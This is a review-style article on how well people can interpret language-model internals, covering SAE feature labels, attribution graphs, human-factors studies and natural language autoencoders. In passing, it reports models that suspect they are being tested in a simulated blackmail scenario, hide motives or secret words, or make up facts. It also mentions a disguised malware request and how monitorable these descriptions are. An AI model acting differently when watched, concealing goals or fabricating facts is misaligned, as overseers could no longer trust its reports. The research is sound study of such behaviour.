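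Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. With the original images, the first model had scored 83% and the second 80%, but the ranking reverses when each model is measured by how far it exceeded its score with the mid-range images.

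Colin and colleagues' tests don't give people answer options to eliminate. People study the images that activate a feature most strongly, with the active areas marked, and then either click where the feature will be active in a new image or describe the feature in their own words. In all, 377 people did this for SAE features from six vision models. The typical clicking score ranged from 71 to 86 across the models, on a scale where 50 is chance. Features that were active in a small part of the image tended to be easier to read. People's confidence did not reliably indicate how well they did. They were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between different people's descriptions.

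Colin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability is unrelated to how readable its features are. Their evidence is weak because six models are too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from none. Their estimated correlations with classification accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, which is compatible with the correlation of −0.5 found across 835 models.

### Naming features from examples

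In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the picture test to language models. Each question shows five 32-token snippets of text, four of which activate an SAE feature, and asks which one doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 features from a small model and averaged 65%, or 78% when the snippets came from the feature's strongest activations. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and under 30% for one in seven.

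An analyst usually wants a name for the feature as well. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters judged whether each feature had a clear explanation, based on the 20 snippets that activated it most strongly and its estimated effect on the model's output. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters made similar judgments about 150 features of one model, and seven raters about 192 features of another, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used similar ratings to compare three types of SAE and found little difference between them.

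These ratings record whether a person could think of an explanation, but not whether it was right. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* warns that raters may be overconfident about a feature that responds to several things and miss abstract features that are hard to spot in a list of examples.

The list is also a biased sample, because it contains only text on which the feature was active. If all 20 snippets are requests for help with something harmful, an analyst might reasonably name the feature "harmful requests". But the analyst can't tell from the list how many other harmful requests leave the feature inactive, and anyone using the feature to detect such requests would need to know that.

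### When a feature stays inactive

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on text similar to its known examples. To measure it, they collected 15 snippets that activated each feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new snippets activated the feature. They did not give the language model a name for the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically written name made the new snippets less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some names were too general.

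In a sparse autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of the features tested scored at least 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new snippets meant to activate them, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor snippets do not explain these failures. In a blinded check, human judges rated 79% of the snippets that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples.

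Only about 6% of these interpretable features were so unreliable, but the method excluded nearly 80% of the SAE's features before testing. It left out features that were rare or that needed more context than a short snippet provides, so the sample may favour simple ones. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. Features in the larger SAEs therefore missed about one similar text in seven.

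One known cause is feature absorption. If an SAE has features for mathematics and for algebra, the mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because the algebra feature is active instead. An analyst who knew only about the mathematics feature would conclude that the model was not doing mathematics.

### When a coffee feature responds to coffins

A feature can also be active on text that does not fit its name. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. One feature in layer 29, near the end of the model, was named "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop" because it responded to the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead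 of its usual "coffin".

Similarly, a feature named for Morocco was active on other words containing "mor", and one named for exposure to hazards was active on a photographer's exposure settings. Other features matched their names well. A different coffee feature, in layer 18, was active on coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed a few words such as "ristretto". Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand, so the cases show that such errors happen but not how often.

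OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote the names, so the study is not direct evidence of human error. But a person could easily make the same mistake. People probably write about coffee much more often than coffins, so a list of top examples for "coff" might contain only "coffee".

Trying the name on new text would catch many of these errors. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write text to match each name, then checked whether the text activated the feature. Default names from Neuronpedia, a website for looking up features, scored between 16 and 38 out of 100, depending on the model and layer. In one case, text written to match a name about web development did not activate the feature at all, while text written to match a more specific name, about the Dart programming language, activated it strongly. The researchers used failures like the web development name to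 train a model that writes names, and its names scored between 27 and 58.

A low score does not always mean the name is wrong, since the feature may have low sensitivity. But the test is easy to do by hand. An analyst who suspects that a coffee feature responds to spelling can type "coffin" and see within seconds whether the feature activates.

### Do people agree with one another?

Few studies have measured whether two people would independently give a feature the same name. More often, people judge names or features that someone else has proposed. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers separately rated how plausible the proposed interpretations of 40 features were, and agreed on whether 37 of them passed. Some agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

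κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The two researchers' kappa was 0.83.

People and AI models agreed less in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026). Three psychologists and a language model each judged which of 723 candidate features were valid. After discussing their disagreements, the psychologists kept 138. The model kept 286, including 103 that the psychologists also kept. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the features the psychologists kept, but the psychologists had rejected 64% of the features the model kept. The two lists agree on 505 of the 723 candidates, or 70%. About 56% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is only about 0.31.

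Other comparisons are more favourable to AI judges. In Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test, two people's scores for 40 features correlated at 0.87, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with a person's at 0.85 across 56 features. In *C²R* (2026), three people explained 30 features and predicted which texts would activate them. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, although the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. AI models therefore seem fairly good at judging which features people will find easy to read, but they are less reliable at deciding which features to keep.

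Colin and colleagues came closest to testing independent naming, since their participants described image features without seeing each other's answers. Software scored the similarity of the descriptions between 0.43 and 0.52, where identical descriptions would score 1. It's hard to know what counts as a good score. Even perfect agreement would not make a name correct, because ten people who saw the same snippets about coffee would probably all write "coffee", even if the feature responded to something else.

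### Millions of names

People can often work out roughly what one feature responds to, and they can check their answer. The examples fit on a screen, and the analyst has to keep only one idea in mind. The number of features is a bigger problem. According to Ronge and colleagues, Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had about 34 million features for one point in the middle of the model, and Anthropic believed that a complete set would be orders of magnitude larger. At one minute per feature, naming them would take:

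34,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 working hours a year ≈ 283 years

Unlike understanding a whole mechanism, naming features is easy to divide among people, because each person can name a feature without knowing what the others have found. A company could hire 283 people for a year or use an AI model to write the 34 million short descriptions. Either way, many descriptions would be untested, and the company still wouldn't know how the features combine to produce an answer.

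## What happens to understanding as an explanation grows?

An explanation of how features combine has to describe several features and the connections between them, so it grows with every feature it covers. Two large sets of experiments from 2018 and 2019 tested how people cope with larger explanations. The experiments used models and rules far simpler than a chatbot, but they measured human limits, which have not changed since.

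### Longer rules and new concepts

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) had people apply rules about the tastes of imaginary aliens. One rule linked being calm, or nodding on a sunny day, with wanting certain foods. Another version of the task matched the aliens' symptoms with medicines. Because the aliens were imaginary, people had to rely on the rules. They answered three kinds of question: what to recommend to an alien, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether that answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed answers from 367. Most of those excluded had failed practice questions.

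The rules looked like the output of a machine-learning system, but the researchers wrote them by hand so that they could vary one thing at a time. They measured how many seconds each addition cost people who answered correctly:

| Addition to the explanation | Food version | Medicine version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
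| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 (could be chance) | 1.9 (could be chance) |

Going from one new concept to five therefore added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added eight or nine. The comparison slightly favours the extra rules, because people could skip to the rule that applied but had to work through every new concept to reach the answer. The effect of length was also less certain, because after correcting for the number of tests it was clear in only one of the two versions, and the paper's text and table disagree about which.

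None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. This doesn't show that people can cope with an explanation of any length, because the longest had only ten rules and the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, which let them take longer over difficult explanations. The type of question mattered more. Questions about what would happen if one fact changed took 9 to 21 seconds longer than questions about what to recommend, and people generally got more of them wrong. An analyst who wonders whether a model would still have refused a reworded request is asking this harder type of question.

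The researchers expected people to be faster when a condition that appeared in several rules had its own name, but people were 8 to 13 seconds slower than when the rules spelled the condition out each time. Each name appeared only twice in a set of rules, and every question concerned a new alien, so people had little chance to get used to the names. They were like the people who had studied Sidney Smith's digit code for only ten minutes. The result therefore may not contradict the idea that naming chunks makes explanations easier to take in. A diagram that introduces thirty newly named features may likewise slow readers down until they have seen the same features in many other diagrams.

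### Seeing the workings and missing the mistake

Extra reading time is a smaller problem than failing to notice that a model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum that added, for example, $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It had either two or eight features, and some people saw the weights while others saw only the predicted price. The versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

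People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. By the usual test of simulatability, they understood the model best. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version without its weights. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than they were.

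The researchers then showed people an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it, because it added the full amount for each bathroom however few bedrooms there were. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The paper reports test statistics, which convert roughly into standard deviations:

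gap ≈ t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here t is the test statistic and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups.

| Experiment | People | What changed | How much less people corrected the error when they saw the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
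| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | 0.37, and 0.35 for an even odder apartment |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference |

These effects are modest. With a gap of 0.35, if one person were picked at random from each group, the person who had not seen the weights would have made the larger correction about 60% of the time. But seeing the weights led to smaller corrections, whereas people usually expect visible workings to help them catch errors.

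Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two possible causes of the gap. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who could see the weights guessed its inflated figure more accurately. The gap remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guess, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole cause. The other possible cause was overload, in which the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. With the warning, the gap disappeared for one apartment and shrank to a difference that could be chance for the other, which fits overload.

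There is less evidence that people also trusted the model too much because they could see how it worked. In the first experiment, people were a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model without them. The second experiment found no reliable difference. Overtrust may be more of a problem in other settings. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and others in which overly detailed explanations from medical software made people trust the software more but also rely on it too much.

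In the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight weights did worse than the other groups at both guessing the model's predictions and estimating prices. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but the result appeared in both experiments. Eight weights are very few compared with the contents of a language model, and in a weighted sum people can work out the effect of each feature separately, without the interactions that they struggle to follow among more than about four variables.

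The participants were online workers who earned between $1 and $2.50 and had no particular reason to study the model. The researchers did have a reason. They saw from the weights that the model valued bathrooms too highly, and they designed the odd apartments around that flaw. Visible internals may therefore help someone who is looking for faults and has time to think, but distract someone who has to judge one case after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the internals until the user asks for them, and having people make their own estimate before seeing the model's. Both would be easy to try in tools for language models.

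### Cutting a graph down to size

Attribution graphs start out much larger than eight weights. Ameisen and colleagues report that even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To make it readable, their software removes the parts that had little influence on the output:

1. It ignores whether each connection strengthens or weakens the feature it leads to, and scales the connections into each feature so that they add up to 1.
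2. It works out how much each feature influences the output along every path. If A is the table of scaled connections, the total influence is B = A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three steps, and so on.
3. It keeps the features with the most influence until they account for a chosen share of the total, and removes weak connections in a similar way.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, which are mostly features, and loses about 20% of the explanation. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one short prompt that asks for an acronym, to which the table adds the number of pairs that the nodes could form:

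| Nodes kept | Completeness | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 | 27,730 |
| 137 | 0.83 | 9,316 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 | 1,485 |
| 27 | 0.58 | 351 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph accounts for. At 27 nodes, the graph leaves more than 40% of that input unexplained, and 27 is still several times as many items as a person can hold in mind. A graph small enough to take in at once would therefore leave out much of the mechanism.

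Some information is missing from the graph itself, so a better layout would not recover it. The method records what information attention moved between tokens, but not why attention moved it. Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature had marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. In another case, a prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which stand for whatever the features fail to capture, so nobody could trace the model's refusal to its source.

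### Grouping features by hand

After the software has pruned a graph, analysts label the remaining features and group those that have the same role. Ameisen and colleagues call these groups supernodes. In their acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for this prompt, so they treated the three as one. In effect, the analysts were chunking the graph for the reader. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed, partly because the right group depends on the question. They also found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones.

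Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these methods to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly completed it with "Austin". In the finished diagram, which is easy to follow, a group of Dallas features activates a group of Texas features, which combines with features for "capital" to produce the answer. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had settled on the groups before running the test, so the test could have proved them wrong.

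The diagram leaves out a lot of detail. One of the Texas features responds specifically to law and government in the state, but the diagram shows it only as part of a group called "Texas". Analysts also leave out parts of the mechanism they consider boring. In an addition problem, for instance, many features indicate only that the text is about numbers. The model needs these features, but they do not explain how it reached a particular answer. Because the omissions are deliberate, Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the diagrams account for. The completeness scores above therefore apply to the pruned graphs, not the simpler diagrams that most readers see. Lindsey and colleagues call the diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications".

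People also mislabel features, and arithmetic offers a rare chance to catch the mistakes. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which showed exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled many features when they had only text examples to go on. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect to do worse with features for subtle kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every possible case. A wrong label in a finished diagram is hard to spot, because the reader no longer sees the evidence for it.

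### Hours for a few words

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method worked, an experienced analyst could often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually had the overall picture within one to two hours, although testing it could take longer. Anthropic, where both teams worked, similarly estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. These are the developers' own impressions from using an interface they designed, so newcomers would probably take longer.

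The cost per success is higher than one to two hours, because most attempts fail. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, each satisfying explanation would cost four to eight hours. Each graph also explains only one output token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, even if every graph worked, the total would be:

1,000 tokens × 1 to 2 hours = 1,000 to 2,000 hours

That is between six months and a year of full-time work, after which the analyst would have a thousand diagrams and would still need to work out how they fit together. In practice, analysts choose a few important tokens and ignore the rest, which is sensible for research but risky for a safety check. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing wrong with a model would be only slight evidence that it was safe, because their method could easily have missed a problem.

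Hours spent studying a graph can still be worthwhile. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, they found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They probably would not have run this test if the graph had not suggested it. One clear case is enough to show that a mechanism exists, though they found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

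These estimates date from March 2025, when Anthropic suggested that AI could help people make sense of the graphs. AI models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that produces attribution graphs for openly available models, and a website for exploring them. This makes graphs easier to obtain, but someone still has to interpret them. Researchers could measure how much time AI saves by timing analysts with and without its help, then test both sets of diagrams by intervening in the model.

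### Do AI-written explanations close the gap?

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a website that uses AI and is meant to help beginners understand analyses of OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. ELIA has three pages. One shows which words of the prompt influenced the answer, another places the prompt on a 3D map of tasks, and the third shows a graph of features similar to an attribution graph. A second AI model explains each display in ordinary language.

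Eighteen computer science students, mostly with little or moderate experience with language models, used the site for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Average scores were 0.95 for novices, 0.98 for students with intermediate experience and 1.00 for experts. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system helped people with little experience understand the analyses almost as well as experts.

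The scores are too high to support this conclusion. Novices averaged 0.95 on nine questions, or about eight and a half correct, so the experts could lead by at most half a question, however much more they understood. Harder questions might have shown a large gap between the two groups, or none.

The sample is also too small to rule out that experience made a substantial difference. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to count as significant by the usual standard, and the observed 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.67.

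Even if novices and experts did understand the displays equally well, the explanations might not be the reason. Eidt and Feldhus do not describe a group that used the site without the explanations. Computer science students might have answered the questions from the displays alone, or from general knowledge. They also often relied on the person running the session for context. The reported scores combine all three pages, so they do not separately measure how well anyone understood the graph of features.

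The interviews are more informative about the graph. Students said that some displays, including the main graph, overwhelmed them with too much information. They preferred a tool that showed a small part of the network at a time. ELIA's graphs were much simpler than the ones Lindsey and colleagues studied, because ELIA's replacement for the model's internals had 512 features per layer, while the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million in total. If the simpler graphs overwhelmed students, an explanation based on the larger replacement would have to leave out far more.

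A more demanding study could randomly assign people to see the graph, the explanation or both, then ask them to predict what the model would answer if someone switched off a particular group of features. People found counterfactual questions like this hardest in Lage's experiments, and nobody could answer this one just by repeating the text. The study could also include some graphs with a wrongly labelled feature, to test whether a fluent explanation makes people less likely to notice the mistake, as the visible weights did with the overpriced apartment.

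## How much of an activation does a written summary keep?

ELIA's second AI model described a graph that the students could also see. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation directly in text, without a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar one at about the same time. One half of an NLA writes a description of an activation, and the other half tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers can therefore score a description without knowing what the activation means.

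### From numbers to text and back

Both halves start as copies of the model that the researchers want to study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
2. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original.
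3. A warm start teaches both halves their jobs. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and summarises what a model might be "thinking about" at the last token. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
4. In the main training, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the best reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by moving its output closer to the true activation.

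Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers scale every activation to the same length beforehand, so the text does not have to convey how large it was. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

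Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. Neither formula requires the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their FVE rose. The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write in English, and a penalty discourages it from drifting too far from that style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically got an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Because FVE uses squared distances, these scores make the reconstructions sound closer than they are. At an FVE of 0.8, the typical distance from the original is 45% (√0.2) of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average activation. At 0.6, it is 63%.

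A summary of under 500 tokens, or about 375 words, contains about 1,900 bits at one bit per character, while one activation in Qwen3-8B takes up 65,536 bits. The reconstructor can make up much of the difference because it began as a copy of the model and so already contains a lot of information about what activations look like. A person reading the same summary doesn't have that information.

### Why a good reconstruction can lose the meaning

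FVE weights all variance equally, though some of it matters more to readers. Suppose that 1% of the variance in a model's activations reflects whether the model suspects it is being tested. An NLA could leave this out of every description and still score 0.99.

Much of the variance seems to concern what the model has just read. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA from the same experiments. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) warm-started an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which describes the final token. It reached 0.67, compared with 0.70 for an NLA warm-started on full summaries. Another, warm-started on summaries that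 Claude had deliberately filled with false statements, reached 0.68. Zhang and Turner used one small model and a small training set, but their results show that a high FVE does not guarantee an informative description.

The reconstructor could even learn to work from the wrong words. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "French" whenever it should have written "Russian", and vice versa, and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The FVE would be the same, but every reader would be misled. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general version of this argument, so no reconstruction score can establish what a reader will learn. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related distinction between identifying an activation and describing it, much as a passport number identifies a person without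 describing them.

Squared error can also fail to reward useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it down to east or west is informative. But east and west have the same average as all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the extra information.

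Lek and colleagues tested what the descriptions convey by giving an AI judge only the descriptions from NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. The judge correctly answered 79 to 86% of questions about properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense. It also picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time, although knowing the topic may often have been enough for that.

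Denamganaï tested for finer detail. AI judges read a description and chose between a true account of a conversation and false versions with one or two claims changed, such as "reality-shifting" to "time-traveling". A score of 0% meant the description helped no more than one from another conversation, and 100% meant the judge was always right. Judges scored 12% with descriptions from a Qwen model and about 25% with ones from a Gemma model, but 92 to 100% when they read the conversation itself. It was much easier to tell which of several conversations a description came from.

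Some of that detail may have been hard to find in the activation itself. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a simple classifier that read activations directly was about three times as accurate on the gist of a text as on specific facts. A verbalizer may still be unable to recover a detail that Nikolaou and colleagues' software could recover by trying every token.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of the couplet that Lindsey and colleagues used to study rhyme planning. The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In about half of their attempts,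 the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". The word "rabbit" in the description therefore corresponded to something the model used, which FVE alone could not have shown.

### What happens when the text gets shorter

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased finished descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points before giving them to the reconstructor. Each change lowered FVE only slightly, so the information was mostly in the text's meaning rather than in a hidden code of particular words or their order. Dingeto found something similar with a released NLA for a Qwen model. Its reconstructions held up after a paraphrase but became much worse when the content words were masked.

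Compressing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictory claims. A shorter or tidier description is easier to read but has less room for information. By the same estimate as before, three 20-word sentences contain about 300 bits, less than a sixth of what fits in 500 tokens.

The reconstructor was trained on longer texts, so some of the loss might come from the unfamiliar format. But French was also unfamiliar and caused little loss, which suggests that most of the loss came from missing content. It is less clear whether a person would need the same content. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work in which removing the paragraph about the final token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. A short summary might keep the topic but lose the exact wording around the last token, which would harm the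 reconstruction much more than it would hinder a reader who can look at the original text.

Researchers could measure the trade-off more directly by training NLAs with limits of 50, 150 and 500 tokens. At each length, they could compare FVE, which measures how much of the activation's variance the reconstructor recovers, with how accurately people answer questions about the model after reading the summaries.

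### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a conversation where the model had switched to Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but references to Russian appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

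They then counted the languages named in the descriptions of five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the language the model eventually used came up consistently well before the switch, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

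The faulty data make this case more convincing than a plausible description alone would be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that they would not have known what to ask a more targeted tool. This argument is only partly persuasive, because anyone who sees a Russian answer might ask what the model had inferred about the user's language. The surprise was how early the idea appeared. People could notice this because the descriptions covered many tokens and nobody had to choose the topic in advance.

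### Twenty-six hours for a page and a half

An NLA describes one activation at a time. If every description reached the 500-token limit, describing one layer's activations for a 1,000-token text would produce:

1,000 activations × 500 tokens = 500,000 tokens, or about 375,000 words

375,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute ≈ 1,576 minutes, or about 26 hours

Reading the raw numbers from one layer of Qwen3-8B at 10 bits per second would take about 1,820 hours, so the descriptions are much faster to read. But one layer's descriptions are still 500 times as long as the original text, which takes just over three minutes to read. Reading the descriptions for all 36 layers would take about 945 hours, or nearly half a working year.

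Bazzani and Mossing capped their descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at 150 tokens, which cuts the time needed to read all the descriptions for one layer to about eight hours. They also tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With one 500-token description for every 64 tokens, an analyst could read descriptions covering the whole text in 25 minutes.

Averaging over more tokens helps when the information is spread across them. Some of Bazzani and Mossing's test models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than elsewhere, so averaging over more tokens made it harder to recover. In other tests, a model made up a fact because a tool it needed was broken. Signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the averaging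 window grew longer than the passage.

Reading only a sample of the descriptions carries a similar risk. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another AI model grade descriptions from 50 random tokens of each conversation. In a simulated blackmail scenario, this method detected suspicion less often than reading the replies, where the model sometimes stated it openly. The statement took up a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right beside it did not mention suspicion.

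The computation required also limits how many activations can be described. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running an NLA on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a less technical account, also rules out using the method for large-scale monitoring during training. Researchers therefore have to choose which activations to describe before they know what the descriptions will contain.

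### Who decides what the text is about?

Activation oracles and feature labels also turn activations into words, and both usually leave a person with less to read. An activation oracle answers a question about one or more activations, and an automatic label is a short description of an SAE feature that an AI model writes in advance. Each method leaves out different things:

| | What decides the content | What it tends to leave out |
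|---|---|---|
| NLA description | What helps rebuild the activation, in a style learned from Claude's summaries | Anything that adds little to FVE |
| Feature label | The SAE's dictionary and the examples used to write the label | How strongly the feature is active, and anything missing from the dictionary |
| Activation oracle | The person who asks the question | Anything nobody asked about |

Zhang and Turner showed that training strongly shapes an NLA's descriptions. They made every warm-start summary include a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 rounds, because a sentence that never changes doesn't help reconstruct any particular activation. Training for reconstruction can also remove information that an analyst wants. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became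 better in the first 100 rounds at revealing when a book was written and how the model might have solved a maths problem. After that, the descriptions became worse at both while reconstruction kept improving.

Labels take much less work to reuse, because a feature needs only one label however often it is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents free software in which AI models write labels from examples of text that activate each feature, then score the labels. But a label describes a feature in general, not what the feature contributed to a particular answer.

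EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested how much of an activation such labels preserve. Its researchers gave an AI model a short text and the labels of features from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and asked which features were active on the last token. With the better of two kinds of label, the model identified 42% of the active features. It also correctly ruled out about 90% of the inactive ones, but only about 50 of the SAE's 131,000 features were active at a time, so at a 10% error rate it would wrongly mark about 13,000 features as active. The model's guesses of how strongly each feature was active had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values.

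The AI models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The test was also harder than most uses of labels, because software can show an analyst exactly which features are active and how strongly. The analyst then reads only the 50 relevant labels, but the SAE must still have a feature for whatever matters. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests on a model with a hidden motive, an SAE trained on general text had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them, which sometimes appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

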